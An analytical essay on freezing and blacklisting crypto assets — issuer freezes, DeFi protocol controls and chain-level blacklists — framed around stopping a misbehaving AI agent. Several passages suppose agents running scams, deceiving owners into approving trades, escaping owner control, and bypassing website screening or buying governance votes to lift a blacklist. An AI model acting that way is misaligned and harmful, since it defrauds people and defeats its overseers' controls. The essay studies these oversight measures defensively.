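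Almost all of this experience is with people, and the sums are much larger than most agents handle. The median USDT freeze on Ethereum caught $53,300, whereas the payers that Ling and colleagues counted on x402 spent an average of about $90 each over 280 days. An agent running a successful scam could hold as much as a human thief, so the issuers' record is a reasonable guide to what would happen to it. For an agent with a few hundred dollars, the main question is whether anyone would bother to get a legal order.

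### Why a freeze can come too late

Wu and colleagues found that Tether and Circle froze over $1.5 billion on Ethereum between November 2017 and August 2025, but that at least 7.3% of the frozen USDT addresses and 18.7% of the frozen USDC addresses were already empty when the freeze took effect.

A freeze is itself a transaction, so the issuer has to pay a fee and wait for someone to put it in a block. It has no priority, even if a court ordered it, and whoever builds the block can put other transactions ahead of it. A freeze can also fail for technical reasons. Between October 2021 and February 2024, eight of Tether's freezes failed because the transactions ran out of gas, meaning that their allowance for computation was too small.

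Wu and colleagues conclude that whoever controls the order of transactions also controls sanctions. Their game-theoretic model predicts that tougher penalties for failed freezes will push issuers to pay more and more for priority and eventually to build blocks themselves.

Their data suggest that this is a small part of the problem so far. They found only nine cases, involving $25.7 million, in which substantial sums left an address within about four minutes of the freeze. About $1.6 billion left between roughly a day and three months before a freeze, though some of that was probably ordinary spending. Finding the addresses sooner would have helped much more than faster block inclusion, which would have done nothing about money that left weeks earlier.

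Bitquery found a similar pattern. When Tether froze an Ethereum address within a week of its first receiving USDT, 41% of the money paid in had already left, compared with 88% when the freeze came after more than six months. Bitquery treats the time from first receipt to freeze as Tether's response time, which seems unfair to Tether because an address may receive USDT months before it is involved in a crime. Older addresses have also had more time to spend money. A few very large addresses dominate the dollar totals, and at the median frozen address on Ethereum, no money had left.

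An AI agent can watch for signs of a freeze day and night and react in seconds, so it might move its stablecoins in time more often than the people in these datasets did. But an agent that doesn't expect a freeze may leave them where they are. Nobody seems to have measured which is more common.

### Speed, discretion and mistakes

The best argument for issuer freezes is that they can block large sums quickly without any change to the blockchain. Tether and Circle blocked about $2.4 billion within roughly an hour of the Binance theft, according to the tracing company TRM Labs (cited in EconoTimes, *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds*, 2026). A freeze also leaves other people's money unaffected when the address belongs only to the agent.

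Issuer freezes require users to trust a company's judgment. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), a study of emergency powers, finds that these freezes are very responsive but raise questions of legitimacy for people who use stablecoins as neutral money.

Requiring a legal order does not solve this, as two cases involving Circle showed in spring 2026. In March, Circle froze 16 wallets that innocent businesses used for everyday payments, because of a sealed civil lawsuit in New York. One of them was a bridge, a contract that many people use to move tokens between blockchains. According to AMLBot's *Circle Froze 16 Business Hot Wallets*, checking the addresses by hand would have caught the error, but apparently the forensics firm, Circle and the court all failed to do so. About a week later, thieves robbed the trading application Drift and moved around $230 million in stolen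 USDC without a freeze, according to Adejumo's *Circle under fire as $230M in stolen USDC flows unblocked* (2026). Circle did not freeze the money because nobody had legally compelled it to.

Circle replied that the technology for faster freezes exists but no law authorizes them, and it asked for legal protection for issuers that act quickly. Such protection would help in cases like Drift, but it would do little for the 16 businesses unless issuers also had to check the addresses and promptly unfreeze any frozen by mistake.

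An issuer can reverse a freeze, but the wait can be very long. Circle released one of the 16 wallets within days, which Francis calls unusually fast in *Circle Unfreezes One of 16 Blacklisted USDC Crypto Wallets Following Backlash*. Tether has released 1,303 addresses, after a median wait of 49 days on Tron and 386 days on Ethereum. BlockSec reports a median of 18 days for addresses that Tether both froze and released in 2025, but this leaves out addresses still frozen at the end of the year.

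Bitquery thinks the released addresses were frozen by mistake, because labelling companies had flagged only four of them as illicit. The lack of a flag is weak evidence of innocence, since the same companies had flagged only about 5% of the addresses that are still frozen. Still, a business that loses access to its working capital for a year could easily fail, even if it eventually gets all the money back. An agent with no owner would have nobody to appeal for it, so a mistaken freeze could last forever.

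The issuer may also profit from the delay, because it invests the reserves behind its coins and keeps the interest, including interest on frozen coins. ICIJ reports that New York prosecutors told US senators this gives Circle a reason to freeze stolen money but not return it.

Frequent freezes give anyone who expects one a reason to hold ether or another asset without an issuer. But computing is priced in dollars, so an agent that saves in ether may be unable to pay for its server after the market falls. It also has to find hosts and trading partners that accept what it holds. These problems are probably small for an agent that only needs to survive a few days, and much larger for one that runs a business.

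Ordinary users may prefer an issuer that intervenes more. Fortune (2026) reports that after the Drift theft, the Solana marketer Nicky Scannella swapped $45,000 of USDC for USDT to reward Tether for a gift to Drift and to punish Circle. Few others seem to have done the same, because the supply of each token on Solana, the blockchain Drift runs on, barely changed the next day.

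## Blocking an agent at decentralised exchanges and lending protocols

An issuer freeze does not affect an agent's ether, so the agent can still sell it on a decentralised exchange or borrow against it at a lending protocol. Preventing this requires acting through the exchange or lending protocol itself, and different people control different parts of these applications.

The Block's *Uniswap has blocked 253 crypto addresses related to stolen funds or sanctions* describes three parts of Uniswap, a large decentralised exchange: code on the blockchain that anyone can use, a website that offers one way to use it, and Uniswap Labs, the US company that develops the code and runs the website. A node service usually passes signed transactions from the website to the blockchain network. At some other applications, a group of people can also pause or change the contracts.

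### Screening at the website

When someone connects a wallet to Uniswap's website, the site sends the address to the tracing company TRM Labs, which rates its risk. Uniswap Labs decides which ratings to accept. If it blocks an address, the site disables every action that would change the blockchain, according to Uniswap Labs' *Asset blocking policy*. The company's wallet app and browser extension use the same criteria.

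Uniswap Labs' *Address Screening Guide* lists sanctions, stolen funds, ransomware and terrorist financing among the reasons for blocking an address. People can email the company about a mistake, though it doesn't control the ratings that outside firms assign. In 2022 Uniswap's website was blocking 253 addresses. At first it also blocked addresses with only an indirect link to sanctioned ones, but Uniswap soon narrowed the rule.

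Website screening hardly affects an AI agent, because the agent's own software can compose transactions and send them to a node without using the website. Uniswap Labs acknowledges that it controls access to the exchange only through its own app. Wang, Xiong and Knottenbelt found in *Blockchain Transaction Censorship* that Uniswap, Aave and dYdX all responded to the Tornado Cash sanctions by screening addresses only at the website. Such screening would catch an agent that uses the site through a browser, as a person does.

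A node service could block more agents, since it receives the signed transaction whatever software composed it. But there are many such services, and anyone can run a node, so an agent refused by one service can easily get around it. A wallet company that holds an agent's keys could act earlier, by checking addresses before it signs anything. Circle offers eligible businesses a tool that checks addresses against risk data. Such checks work only for agents whose keys are held by a company that runs them.

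### What the contracts allow

Nobody can change the code of Uniswap's version 3 pools, and the code has no function for refusing a user, so Uniswap Labs cannot stop an agent from trading in them. Immutability can also matter in court. In 2024, a US appeals court ruled that OFAC could not block Tornado Cash's immutable contracts as property.

Aave, a lending protocol, gives its administrators much more control. They can freeze or pause a single asset, and they can also pause the whole market at once. Aave's documentation describes what users can still do in each case:

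| | Frozen asset | Paused asset |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit or add collateral | No | No |
| Borrow | No | No |
| Repay a loan | Yes | No |
| Withdraw a deposit | Yes | No |
| Liquidate someone else's loan | Yes | No |

The documentation lists no function for blocking one user. If the administrators freeze an asset to stop an agent, the agent can still withdraw its deposit unless it needs the deposit as collateral. If they pause the asset, they trap the agent's deposit along with everybody else's.

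A guardian group holds these emergency powers on 19 networks, and four of its seven members must sign before it can act. Aave reports that over a 12-month period, members' median signing times ranged from under a minute to about 20 minutes. It plans four scheduled checks and one surprise drill a year to check that members can still respond. It keeps their names secret to protect them from attack, which also makes it harder for a victim to know whom to ask for help.

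Holders of the AAVE token can go further than the guardian by voting. Aave's list of contracts shows that governance can upgrade the main contract through which users deposit and borrow, so a vote could in principle add a blacklist. Votes so far seem to have concerned whole assets and markets. For example, governance closed the market on the Aptos blockchain to new deposits and loans, though users there can still repay and withdraw.

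In November 2026 LlamaRisk, which advises Aave on risk, proposed freezing three tokens used as collateral worth $538.6 million. EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026) reports that a forum post signed in the name of the founder of StakeWise, which issues one of the tokens, asked for a separate vote on it. Debates like this are far too slow to stop an agent in the middle of a theft, though they are a reasonable way to make lasting changes.

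A market can also admit only approved users. Aave's Horizon market accepts tokenized real-world assets as collateral, and the issuers of those tokens decide who may hold them, so an agent they haven't approved has no collateral to borrow against. When Aave froze its other markets after the Binance theft, Horizon stayed open because its collateral rules already kept the attacker out, as 蕃新聞's *幣安駭案波及DeFi Aave解凍V3、V4市場 USDT等9資產暫停作抵押* (2026) reports.

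If a protocol admits only approved addresses, its operator does not have to keep searching for an agent's new addresses, because these are excluded by default. The operator also knows who is behind each approved address and can contact them if an approved agent misbehaves.

But such markets are small, so an agent that can't use Horizon has plenty of other places to borrow. LlamaRisk's *Monthly Community Update* put Horizon's net loans at $99 million in the first half of 2026. Aave as a whole had about $17.8 billion in outstanding loans that April, according to Glassnode's *Anatomy of a Liquidity Freeze*, so Horizon's share was well under 1%.

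### Why stopping one user can stop a market

When an agent deposits ether in Aave, the ether goes into a pool with other users' deposits. The agent gets receipt tokens that let it withdraw the same amount later, plus interest.

A token issuer can't freeze one user's share of a pool. In theory Aave could, by refusing to honour that user's receipts, because the receipts record how much it owes each address. But its contracts have no function for this, so for now the guardian can only act on everyone at once.

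At 17:35 UTC on 18 April 2026, a thief took 116,500 rsETH, a token backed by ether, from a project called Kelp DAO. The tokens were worth about $292 million. Within 46 minutes the thief had deposited most of them as collateral at Aave and two other lending protocols and borrowed about $236 million in ether-based tokens.

Glassnode reports that the thief used only seven addresses at Aave, where they borrowed about $193 million. The guardian couldn't block those addresses, so it froze rsETH for everyone at 18:52, after the thief had finished borrowing.

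Other depositors worried that the stolen collateral was worthless and rushed to withdraw. At 17:00 they could have withdrawn $689 million of WETH, which is ether in token form. By 19:00 only $1.5 million was available, because the rest was out on loan. Aave's *rsETH incident* (2026), a notice posted that day, described all pools as safe and fully operational, although some depositors could not withdraw. Some borrowed a total of about $300 million in stablecoins against their stuck deposits to get some money out.

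The guardian also froze WETH at 02:28 the next morning. This blocked new deposits, which were the main way for the pool to refill, though Glassnode points out that it didn't cause the shortage, which had started seven hours earlier. Bloomberg's *Crypto Hack Sparks $9 Billion Outflows From Top DeFi Lender* (2026) put net withdrawals at about $9 billion by 20 April. LlamaRisk estimated that between $124 million and $230 million of Aave's loans might never be repaid.

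Some lending protocols keep their markets separate so that losses in one don't spread to the others. Morpho, which works this way, lost about $1 million across two of its roughly 500 vaults, and Glassnode credits the design for limiting the loss. The design probably helped, but the choice of collateral mattered too. SparkLend lost nothing because it had stopped accepting rsETH in January.

Separate markets would make stopping an agent less disruptive, since a pause would affect only the people who share the agent's market. They also divide the available money, which makes large loans harder to get. Aave has not adopted them, and its newest version, V4, still uses [a central vault that holds all assets], according to ChainSecurity's *AaveLabs AaveV4 Audit*.

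### What happens to a loan the agent can't manage

Blocking an agent that has a loan can cost it much more than access to the market. Suppose an agent deposits 1,000 ETH at $2,000 each and borrows $1.2 million in USDC. The liquidation threshold is 80%, meaning that the protocol counts 80% of the collateral's value towards covering the debt. The loan's health factor is:

health factor = collateral × threshold / debt = $2.0 million × 0.8 / $1.2 million = 1.33

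Other users may liquidate the loan once its health factor falls below 1. That happens when ether drops below $1,500, a fall of 25%.

An agent that is free to act can easily prevent this. With ether at $1,500, repaying $200,000 or adding 200 ETH would raise the health factor to 1.2. If Circle has blacklisted its address, the agent can't repay in USDC but can still add ether. If Aave has frozen ether but not USDC, the agent can repay but can't add ether. If the agent has lost its key, or no validator will include its transactions, it can do neither.

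Suppose it can do neither, and ether falls just below $1,500. Under the rules in Aave's documentation, a liquidator may repay up to half of the debt, here $600,000, and take collateral of the same value plus a bonus. With a 5% bonus, the liquidator gets $630,000 worth of ether, or about 420 ETH, and makes $30,000 before costs and any share of the bonus that the protocol takes.

The agent is left with about 580 ETH, worth $870,000, and a debt of $600,000. Its equity (collateral minus debt) has fallen from $300,000 to $270,000. It had already lost $500,000 to the fall in ether's price, but that would have happened anyway. The health factor is back to 1.16, and the loan is safe from liquidation unless ether falls below about $1,293.

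If the price falls too fast for liquidators to act in time, the outcome is worse:

| Price of ether | Collateral | Health factor | If nobody has liquidated the loan yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $2,000,000 | 1.33 | The loan is safe |
| $1,500 | $1,500,000 | 1.00 | Any further fall allows liquidation of half the debt |
| $1,425 | $1,425,000 | 0.95 | Liquidators may repay the whole debt |
| $1,100 | $1,100,000 | 0.73 | The collateral is worth less than the debt |

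At $1,425, a liquidator could repay the full $1.2 million and take $1.26 million worth of ether, leaving the agent with $165,000.

The people who lent the USDC lose nothing as long as liquidators act in time. But they can lose money if the guardian pauses the market to stop the agent, because a pause also stops liquidators. If ether fell to $1,100 during the pause, a liquidator who took all the collateral afterwards at a 5% bonus would repay only about $1.05 million of the debt. The lenders would lose the remaining $150,000 or so, unless the protocol had a reserve to cover it.

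Aave can delay liquidations after a pause to give borrowers time to repay, but that doesn't help a borrower that is still blocked. Lenders can also lose money if the collateral itself is frozen or collapses in value, as iProUP's *Golpe a Binance* explains.

A temporary block can therefore cause a permanent loss. If the agent turns out to be harmless, unblocking it won't bring back the $30,000. If it stole the ether, the liquidator's profit comes out of money that the victims might have recovered. The agent may also have already spent the $1.2 million it borrowed, and liquidation doesn't recover that money.

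Whoever blocks the agent can avoid much of this damage by keeping enough collateral behind its loan. Aave lets anyone repay another address's debt or add collateral on its behalf, so an owner who has shut down a faulty agent could do this from a different address. The owner of a harmless agent would probably do so. If the deposit was stolen, somebody would have to put up money before knowing whether they could recover it.

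### Guardrails built for agents

Most of the guardrails that Marino and Juels propose take effect before an agent reaches an exchange or lending protocol. For each, it matters who would have to adopt it and whether they would want to.

The agent's owner or wallet company would have to adopt spending limits. A limit in the software that runs the agent is easy to set up, but anyone who takes over that software can remove it. Algithami describes a sturdier option, account abstraction, which lets an account have its own programmable rules for approving transactions. Every node enforces those rules, so an intruder who controls the agent can't exceed the limit unless the agent can change it.

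A spending limit can backfire, as the loan example shows. An agent allowed to spend $10,000 a day would need 20 days to repay $200,000, and ether can fall 25% in much less time. Exempting repayments from the limit would be sensible, but only for the agent's own loans. Otherwise the agent could give its money away by repaying someone else's loan.

Human co-signatures also require the owner to be available whenever the agent needs approval. An owner who is asleep when ether crashes could lose collateral, as a blocked agent would. Marino and Juels warn that an agent might deceive people into approving whatever it proposes. That seems a bigger danger for an owner who approves 100 small trades a day than for one who sees only unusually large ones. They suggest that a more trusted agent could co-sign instead. This would be much faster, but two agents built on the same model might make the same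 mistakes.

A kill switch is for contracts that an agent deploys, such as the pyramid scheme in Marino and Juels' example. Chainlink's *PausePolicy* documents a ready-made version with a single on/off setting. While the switch is on, the contract rejects every call to the functions that its deployer chose to protect.

A switch that blocks only deposits would let the owner keep new victims out of a fraudulent contract while existing ones withdraw what they can. Blocking withdrawals too would trap the existing victims' money, and anyone who stole the key to the switch could hold that money for ransom.

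Whoever deploys the contract has to include the switch, but here the agent deploys it. An owner can require a switch by letting the agent deploy only from approved templates that include one, and companies that sell tools for agents could make such templates the default. This would help with honest agents that make mistakes or get hacked, but not with an agent whose owner wants the fraud to continue, or one that controls its own key and has no owner.

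Marino and Juels also want developers to test models for harmful behaviour on blockchains before release, including a tendency to create scam contracts. This testing could help even with agents whose owners take no precautions, since those owners still have to get a model from somewhere. But a model that passes can still do harm if its owner tells it to or someone tricks it into doing so.

Lending protocols could adopt their own limits. After the April theft, Aave users proposed capping how much of an asset people can borrow in a given period, which would give the guardian time to react. Others wanted lower limits for new addresses. One user objected that borrowers can always get around per-address limits and suggested a cap on each asset instead.

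The cap on each asset looks like the better idea, because it doesn't require anyone to identify an agent's addresses. It would sometimes make honest borrowers wait, and a thief could use up the whole allowance before they got any. Aave's governance would have to approve the cap, but it would then apply to every agent that borrows there, even if the agent's owner had taken no precautions.

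## Blacklists enforced by a blockchain's own rules

A chain-level blacklist is a rule in the node software, or a setting that validators share, that rejects transactions from listed addresses. On that blockchain, a listed agent can no longer send coins, trade, repay a loan or call the contracts it deployed. Circle can freeze an agent's USDC but not its ether, and Aave has no way to block a single borrower, whereas a chain-level blacklist stops the agent from spending ether or borrowing from Aave.

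### Where the list is kept

Developers can write the addresses into the software that every node runs. VeChain's developers did this after a thief took about $6.6 million in the chain's VET tokens in December 2019. Bybit's *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025), a study by the crypto exchange's security lab, reports that the list stopped 469 addresses from signing transactions. Anyone can read a hard-coded list, because the code is public. The developers decide what goes on it, but it has no effect until validators install the new version. Removing an address requires another release.

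An operator who keeps running the old version still treats the listed addresses like any others. If most validators have upgraded and their software checks whole blocks, they reject any block from that operator that includes a transaction from a listed address, and the operator loses the block's reward. If only a few have upgraded, the transaction goes through, and the upgraded nodes must accept it or split off onto their own chain. Some software checks only the queue of waiting transactions, which is weaker because each node then filters only what it passes on or puts in its own blocks.

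Each Sui validator keeps its blacklist in a configuration file on its own machine, where outsiders can't see it. To add an address, the validator edits the file and restarts its node, without waiting for new software. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators who together hold more than two-thirds of the stake, meaning the tokens validators have locked up. Once validators with at least a third of the stake list an address, its transactions fail. A validator that doesn't apply the list faces no penalty, but its approval alone can't get the transaction through.

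HECO, a blockchain started by the exchange Huobi, stores its blacklist in a smart contract. An administrator, typically a group whose members must sign together, adds an address by sending a transaction, and every node reads the updated list from the blockchain without restarting. The administrator can block an address from sending, receiving or both. A node that ignored the list would accept blocks that the others reject and could no longer take part in the network.

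Developers at IOTA, another blockchain, have written a more elaborate version. Under the *DenyRuleSet*, a denied address can't send transactions or pay other people's fees, but it can still receive assets. The rules can also deny particular assets and programs, and a switch can reject all user transactions. *TransactionDenyRulesUpdate* specifies that each change leaves a record of the addresses it added or removed, so the public could check how the administrators use their power.

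An on-chain list is the quickest to change, so it is the best of these designs for blocking an agent that keeps moving to new addresses. It also lets whoever holds the administrator's keys cut off any user almost immediately. A hard-coded list is much slower to change, but validators can read it before they install it.

Any of these lists can fail if it covers too little. When the Sonic blockchain froze an address belonging to the thief who robbed the exchange Balancer, the freeze applied only to Sonic's own coin. The thief moved roughly $3 million in other tokens, according to the security firm GoPlus, cited in Protos' *Bybit freeze exposé highlights decentralization transparency issues*.

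### How many blockchains can do this

Few chains mention freezing functions in their public documentation, so Bybit's researchers looked for them in the code. They tried different prompts on the code of Sui, which they knew had such a function, until an AI model, Claude Opus 4.1, identified it reliably. The model then searched the code of 166 blockchains that Bybit supports. It looked for a list of addresses, a way to load that list quickly, and a step that rejects transactions from the addresses on it. Analysts followed up by hand, and Bybit announced the results on 12 November 2025.

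| Where the list is | Chains | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Node software | 5 | BNB Chain, VeChain, XDC |
| Validators' configuration files | 10 | Sui, Aptos, EOS, Linea |
| On-chain contract | 1 | HECO |

Another 19 chains could add a freezing function with fairly small changes. Most belong to the Cosmos family of blockchains, which are built from shared software. That software already has a list that stops users from sending coins to certain internal accounts. Developers could extend the list to a thief's address, though every node would then have to upgrade. The 19 also include Arbitrum. Five months later, its emergency committee froze about 30,766 ether held by the Kelp DAO thief, according to the Arbitrum Security Council's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026).

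The model produced both false positives and false negatives. On a chain called Symbol, it misclassified a feature that lets users refuse payments from particular senders as a network-wide freeze. It initially cleared Plume because the researchers hadn't given it the second repository, which held the freezing code. The analysts caught both errors, but they used the model as a filter, so they may never have checked other chains that it wrongly cleared. Osmosis, a Cosmos chain, was among the 166 and appears on neither list, although its developers had hard-coded a blacklist by 2022 and went on to freeze accounts twice in 2026. The figures of 16 and 19 are therefore best read as minimums.

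VeChain called the report "clickbait" and "factually incorrect". It told Protos that its software lets validators reject transactions only after a governance decision, and that nobody can freeze, move or seize funds unilaterally. It said that in 2019 the community approved a one-time blocklist, and later the burning of 727 million VET.

VeChain and Bybit mostly disagree about who has the power to freeze assets. VeChain accepts that its software contains checks that can make an address's assets immovable, and Bybit's definition explicitly includes chains where a governance group decides. VeChain's objection is fair against anyone who reads the report as saying that one company can freeze accounts at will, but a listed address's assets are frozen whoever decides.

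Armin Reiter of A31 Labs made a more useful criticism, also in Protos, that any blockchain can add a freeze, so the important question is whether its validators or miners would accept one. Having a freeze function already in the code shows how quickly a chain could act, but is weaker evidence of whether it would.

### Ethereum and The DAO, 2016

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. It raised more than $150 million of ether from 11,000 backers and held about 15% of the ether in circulation, according to The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack*. On 17 June 2016, someone exploited a bug to move about $53 million of it into a separate contract, known as the Dark DAO. That contract's rules blocked withdrawals for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do.

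At the time, miners produced Ethereum's blocks, competing with one another by using computing power. Developers offered them a soft fork, which makes the rules stricter, so nodes running older software still accept the new blocks. Miners who upgraded would treat any transaction that called the Dark DAO as invalid and reject any block that contained one. In *DAO Wars*, Szilágyi (2016) put the choice to the community on 24 June, when many people were already calling for a more drastic hard fork.

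Miners were to vote on the soft fork by slightly raising or lowering the gas limit, which caps the computation in each block. The fork would take effect only if the limit was 4 million or less at block 1,800,000.

On 28 June, two days before the expected start, Tjaden Hess, River Keefer and a co-author warned on the blog Hacking Distributed (2016) that the soft fork would let anyone clog the network at almost no cost. Ethereum's developers issued *Security Alert* the same day, in which Lange (2016) rated both the problem's likelihood and its severity as high. The developers abandoned the soft fork.

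In July they released a hard fork, a change that older software rejects, so nodes that don't upgrade split from those that do. It moved the ether directly into a contract from which The DAO's backers could withdraw it. Most of the network adopted the change. A minority refused because they believed nobody should rewrite the ledger, and they kept running the original chain as Ethereum Classic, where the thief still had the stolen funds.

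The hard fork took back the stolen ether without creating a blacklist, so the thief could keep using the same addresses on Ethereum. If a chain used a similar fork to recover funds stolen by an AI agent, the agent could also keep using its addresses.

### Why it costs so much to filter by outcome

Before running a transaction, a validator can see who signed it but often can't see which contracts it will call. One contract can call another, and which one it calls may depend on the state of the ledger at that moment. No general method can predict what every program will do without running it. A validator who wants to exclude transactions that touch a blacklisted contract must therefore run them first.

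When an Ethereum transaction fails, it normally still goes into a block, without its intended effects, and the sender pays the block's producer for the computation. The soft fork gave miners no way to collect a fee like this from a transaction that touched the Dark DAO. If a miner had recorded such a transaction as failed, other nodes would have calculated a different result and rejected the block. The miner therefore had to include the transaction with all its effects or leave it out and forgo the fee.

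Suppose a miner executes 100 equally demanding transactions and finds that 90 of them touch the listed contract. The miner has done all the work but collects only 10 fees. The senders of the other 90 pay nothing, however high a fee they offered. Hacking Distributed predicted that such an attack would fill the blockchain with mostly empty blocks, which would delay everyone's transactions without letting anyone steal more money.

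The partial remedies also had drawbacks. Lowering the limit on computation per transaction would reduce the wasted work but exclude complex contracts. Banning any address that sent an offending transaction would slow an attacker down, but it could also block contracts that someone had exploited to make the call.

A week later, Hacking Distributed's *Ethereum is Inherently Secure Against Censorship* (2016) extended the argument to any attempt by a majority of miners to exclude transactions based on the effects of executing them. The argument holds for that kind of filter, but the title is too broad because miners and validators can also filter by sender.

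Filtering by sender, as VeChain's list does, takes little computation because the validator only has to compare the signer's address with the list. However, it blocks only transactions that the listed address itself signs. If an AI agent has launched a pyramid scheme as a smart contract, listing the agent stops it from calling the contract, but victims can keep paying in.

A chain can also require each transaction to declare in advance what it will use. Sui's *Object Model* explains that a transaction must name its input objects, such as a coin or a trading pool. Validators can compare these with their blacklists before executing the transaction. IOTA can also reject a transaction that depends, even indirectly, on a listed program, which could keep new victims out of the pyramid scheme.

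This approach is hard to add to an existing blockchain because wallets and applications would have to prepare transactions differently. In 2016, Hacking Distributed rejected declared call targets for Ethereum as a needless complication that there was no time to test.

Another solution is to have any transaction that touches a listed address fail in the ordinary way, with the sender still paying the fee. Circle's contract already does this for frozen USDC. Doing the same for every asset would require a hard fork, and all the chain's nodes would have to agree on the list at all times. The attack would no longer be free, but anyone who objected to the list would have to leave the chain.

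### Sui and the Cetus theft, 2025

On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, a decentralised exchange on Sui. Validators, working with the Sui Foundation, added the thief's addresses to their configuration files and restarted their nodes. This froze $162 million, or about 73% of the stolen money.

The function had been in Sui's software since April 2023. wublock's *How Did Sui Freeze $160M from a Hacker?* reposts one commentator's view that without the function, Cetus would have had to call 113 validators one by one, and the freeze would have come too late. Blockworks reported that the freeze required neither a vote nor a protocol upgrade.

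Getting the money back was harder because only the thief had the keys. Mysten Labs, the company that develops Sui, proposed code that would let a chosen recovery transaction skip the signature check, then withdrew it within hours after a backlash. A few days later, validators voted on a similar but narrower plan. According to the Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident*, the plan allowed one address to act for the thief's two accounts, but only in two transactions fixed in advance.

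Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted in favour, and the Foundation left its own stake out of the count. The money went to a wallet that needs four of six signatures. Cetus, the Foundation and the auditor OtterSec hold two keys each.

Nobody voted on the freeze, only on the recovery. A vote before the freeze would have given the thief days to move the money. It seems reasonable to freeze first and decide later when a theft is obvious and the decision comes within a week. It would be much harder to justify doing the same to an AI agent that somebody merely suspected of misbehaving.

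Aptos, a blockchain with similar technology, added its own transaction filter on 4 July, about six weeks after the theft.

### Osmosis and the exposed wallets, 2026

Osmosis is a decentralised exchange with its own blockchain. By 2022 its developers had hard-coded a list of Ethereum addresses under OFAC sanctions, and users could not withdraw funds to those addresses. Rosa (2022), in *Remove blocked.go from Osmosis*, proposed deleting the list and asked why anyone would want a blockchain that keeps the restrictions of ordinary web services. The proposal also included the main argument for keeping the list, which was that removing it would expose validators and developers to legal risk. Of the votes, 5% were in favour, 29% were against and 64% were abstentions.

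In September 2026, the developers went further and used an emergency upgrade to freeze 22.65 allBTC, a bitcoin token used on Osmosis, in a thief's account, according to Protos' *Osmosis took 74 days to discover 40-BTC Nomic exploit*. The thief had used bugs in another project, Nomic, to create 40 unbacked bitcoin tokens on Osmosis, and nobody noticed for 74 days. Before the freeze, the thief had already cashed out about $1 million through Ethereum.

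In November 2026, a flaw at Web3Auth, a service that lets people open a crypto wallet with a Google or Apple account, exposed the private keys of some Keplr wallet users. Keplr's co-founder estimated that the flaw affected about 20% of the wallet's Google and Apple accounts. Without a governance vote, Osmosis responded with a patch that froze 64 accounts indefinitely and restricted about 84,000 exposed wallets.

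The patch restricted more than 1,300 exposed wallets for every account it froze. One technical reason to restrict the victims too is that a thief who has copied a private key produces the same signatures as the owner, so the blockchain can't block the thief's transactions while allowing the owner's. The same problem would arise if an AI agent escaped its owner's control with a copy of the key. A chain-level restriction could stop the agent from spending, but it would also lock out the owner, who would need some other way to prove ownership.

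The confusion that weekend also shows how easily a hurried blacklist can include the wrong people. Bitquery reported that a thief had collected about $6 million from more than 44,000 Keplr wallets. But all eight addresses it had linked to the thief were on a list of recovery addresses that Web3Auth then published, according to The Block's *Web3Auth says it frontran hackers by moving $5.6 million* (2026). Web3Auth had been emptying vulnerable wallets before the attacker could reach them. If validators had blacklisted those eight addresses because of Bitquery's report, they would have frozen the rescued money.

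Osmosis had a good reason to move quickly, since anyone with the keys could empty the wallets at any moment. That urgency justifies acting without a vote better than it justifies leaving out an end date. On Sui, a vote held within days settled what would happen to the frozen money. On Osmosis, a person wrongly included among the 64 has no end date to wait for and must persuade others to change the software again.

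### Why some chains can act within hours

Sui had little more than a hundred validators, all running software from the same company, and a foundation that could reach them. BNB Chain was in a similar position in October 2022, when a thief exploited a flaw in its bridge to create 2 million BNB, worth about $570 million. Its core team and validators paused the chain, then released software that blacklisted the thief's address. Only $100 million to $110 million left the chain.

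The number of validators can be misleading. Bitcoinist's *SUI's $220 Million Crypto Hack Fuels Centralization Backlash* reported a dispute in which a commentator named Gupta argued that a thousand small validators are useless if one validator holds more than 33% of the stake. A critic named Bons replied that 114 validators were far too few and that a chain needs at least 1,000 to avoid such censorship. Gupta has the better argument about Sui's kind of blacklist, because a third of the stake is enough to block a transaction. But having many independent operators still makes it harder to reach an agreement secretly or hastily.

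Bitcoin and Ethereum have no chain-level blacklist. In Bitcoin's case, the obstacle is a lack of agreement rather than technology. A Bitcoin transaction specifies the coins it spends, so miners could check it against a list without doing much unpaid work. But Reiter told Protos that Bitcoin's users have a strong consensus against freezes. Even much milder restrictions meet resistance. When developers discussed a temporary limit on storing data in October 2025, one participant in the Bitcoin Development Mailing List's *[BIP Proposal] Reduced Data Temporary Softfork* (2025) objected that Bitcoin should stay neutral about how people use data as long as they follow the rules and pay the fee.

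Ethereum could also filter transactions by sender, but separate teams write its node software. Each team would have to add the blacklist, and then a very large number of operators would have to install the update. If some refused, the chain could split as it did in 2016, and this time exchanges, lending protocols and stablecoin issuers would all have to choose which chain to support. The 2016 fork was possible partly because the stolen ether was locked for weeks. An agent's ether usually isn't locked, so the agent could move it long before the dispute was settled.

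A chain whose participants can easily coordinate can also be easy to take over. In September 2026, an attacker spent $20,199 on voting tokens for Neutron, a Cosmos chain that its developers had wound down to long-term maintenance, and used them to pass a proposal that gave the attacker control of two applications holding about $9.3 million, according to Protos' *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*. The proposal was titled "AI Agent Takeover", but Protos reports no evidence that an AI was involved. If token holders can edit a chain's blacklist by vote, a blacklisted agent with enough money could buy the votes to remove itself.

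### An agent with assets on several chains

A chain-level ban applies only to that chain. Suppose an agent has $5,000 on Sui, $3,000 on Ethereum and $2,000 on BNB Chain. If Sui's validators blacklist its address, it immediately loses the use of half its money, including any SUI, the chain's own coin, which no issuer could have frozen. If the agent has a loan on Sui, it can't add collateral, so it may lose the collateral it has already posted. It can still operate as before on the other two chains.

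Ethereum and BNB Chain use the same address format, and one key controls the same address on both, so BNB Chain's developers could easily copy an entry from an Ethereum-based list. They would still have to decide that the listing was justified and get validators to install it. Ethereum's validators would have no obligation to block the address too.

Whether the ban disables the agent depends largely on where it earns money and pays its bills. If it pays for its server from Ethereum, it can keep running without Sui. If its customers pay it on Sui, losing that income is a bigger problem than losing half its savings. Under rules like IOTA's, those customers could keep sending money to an address that can't spend it.

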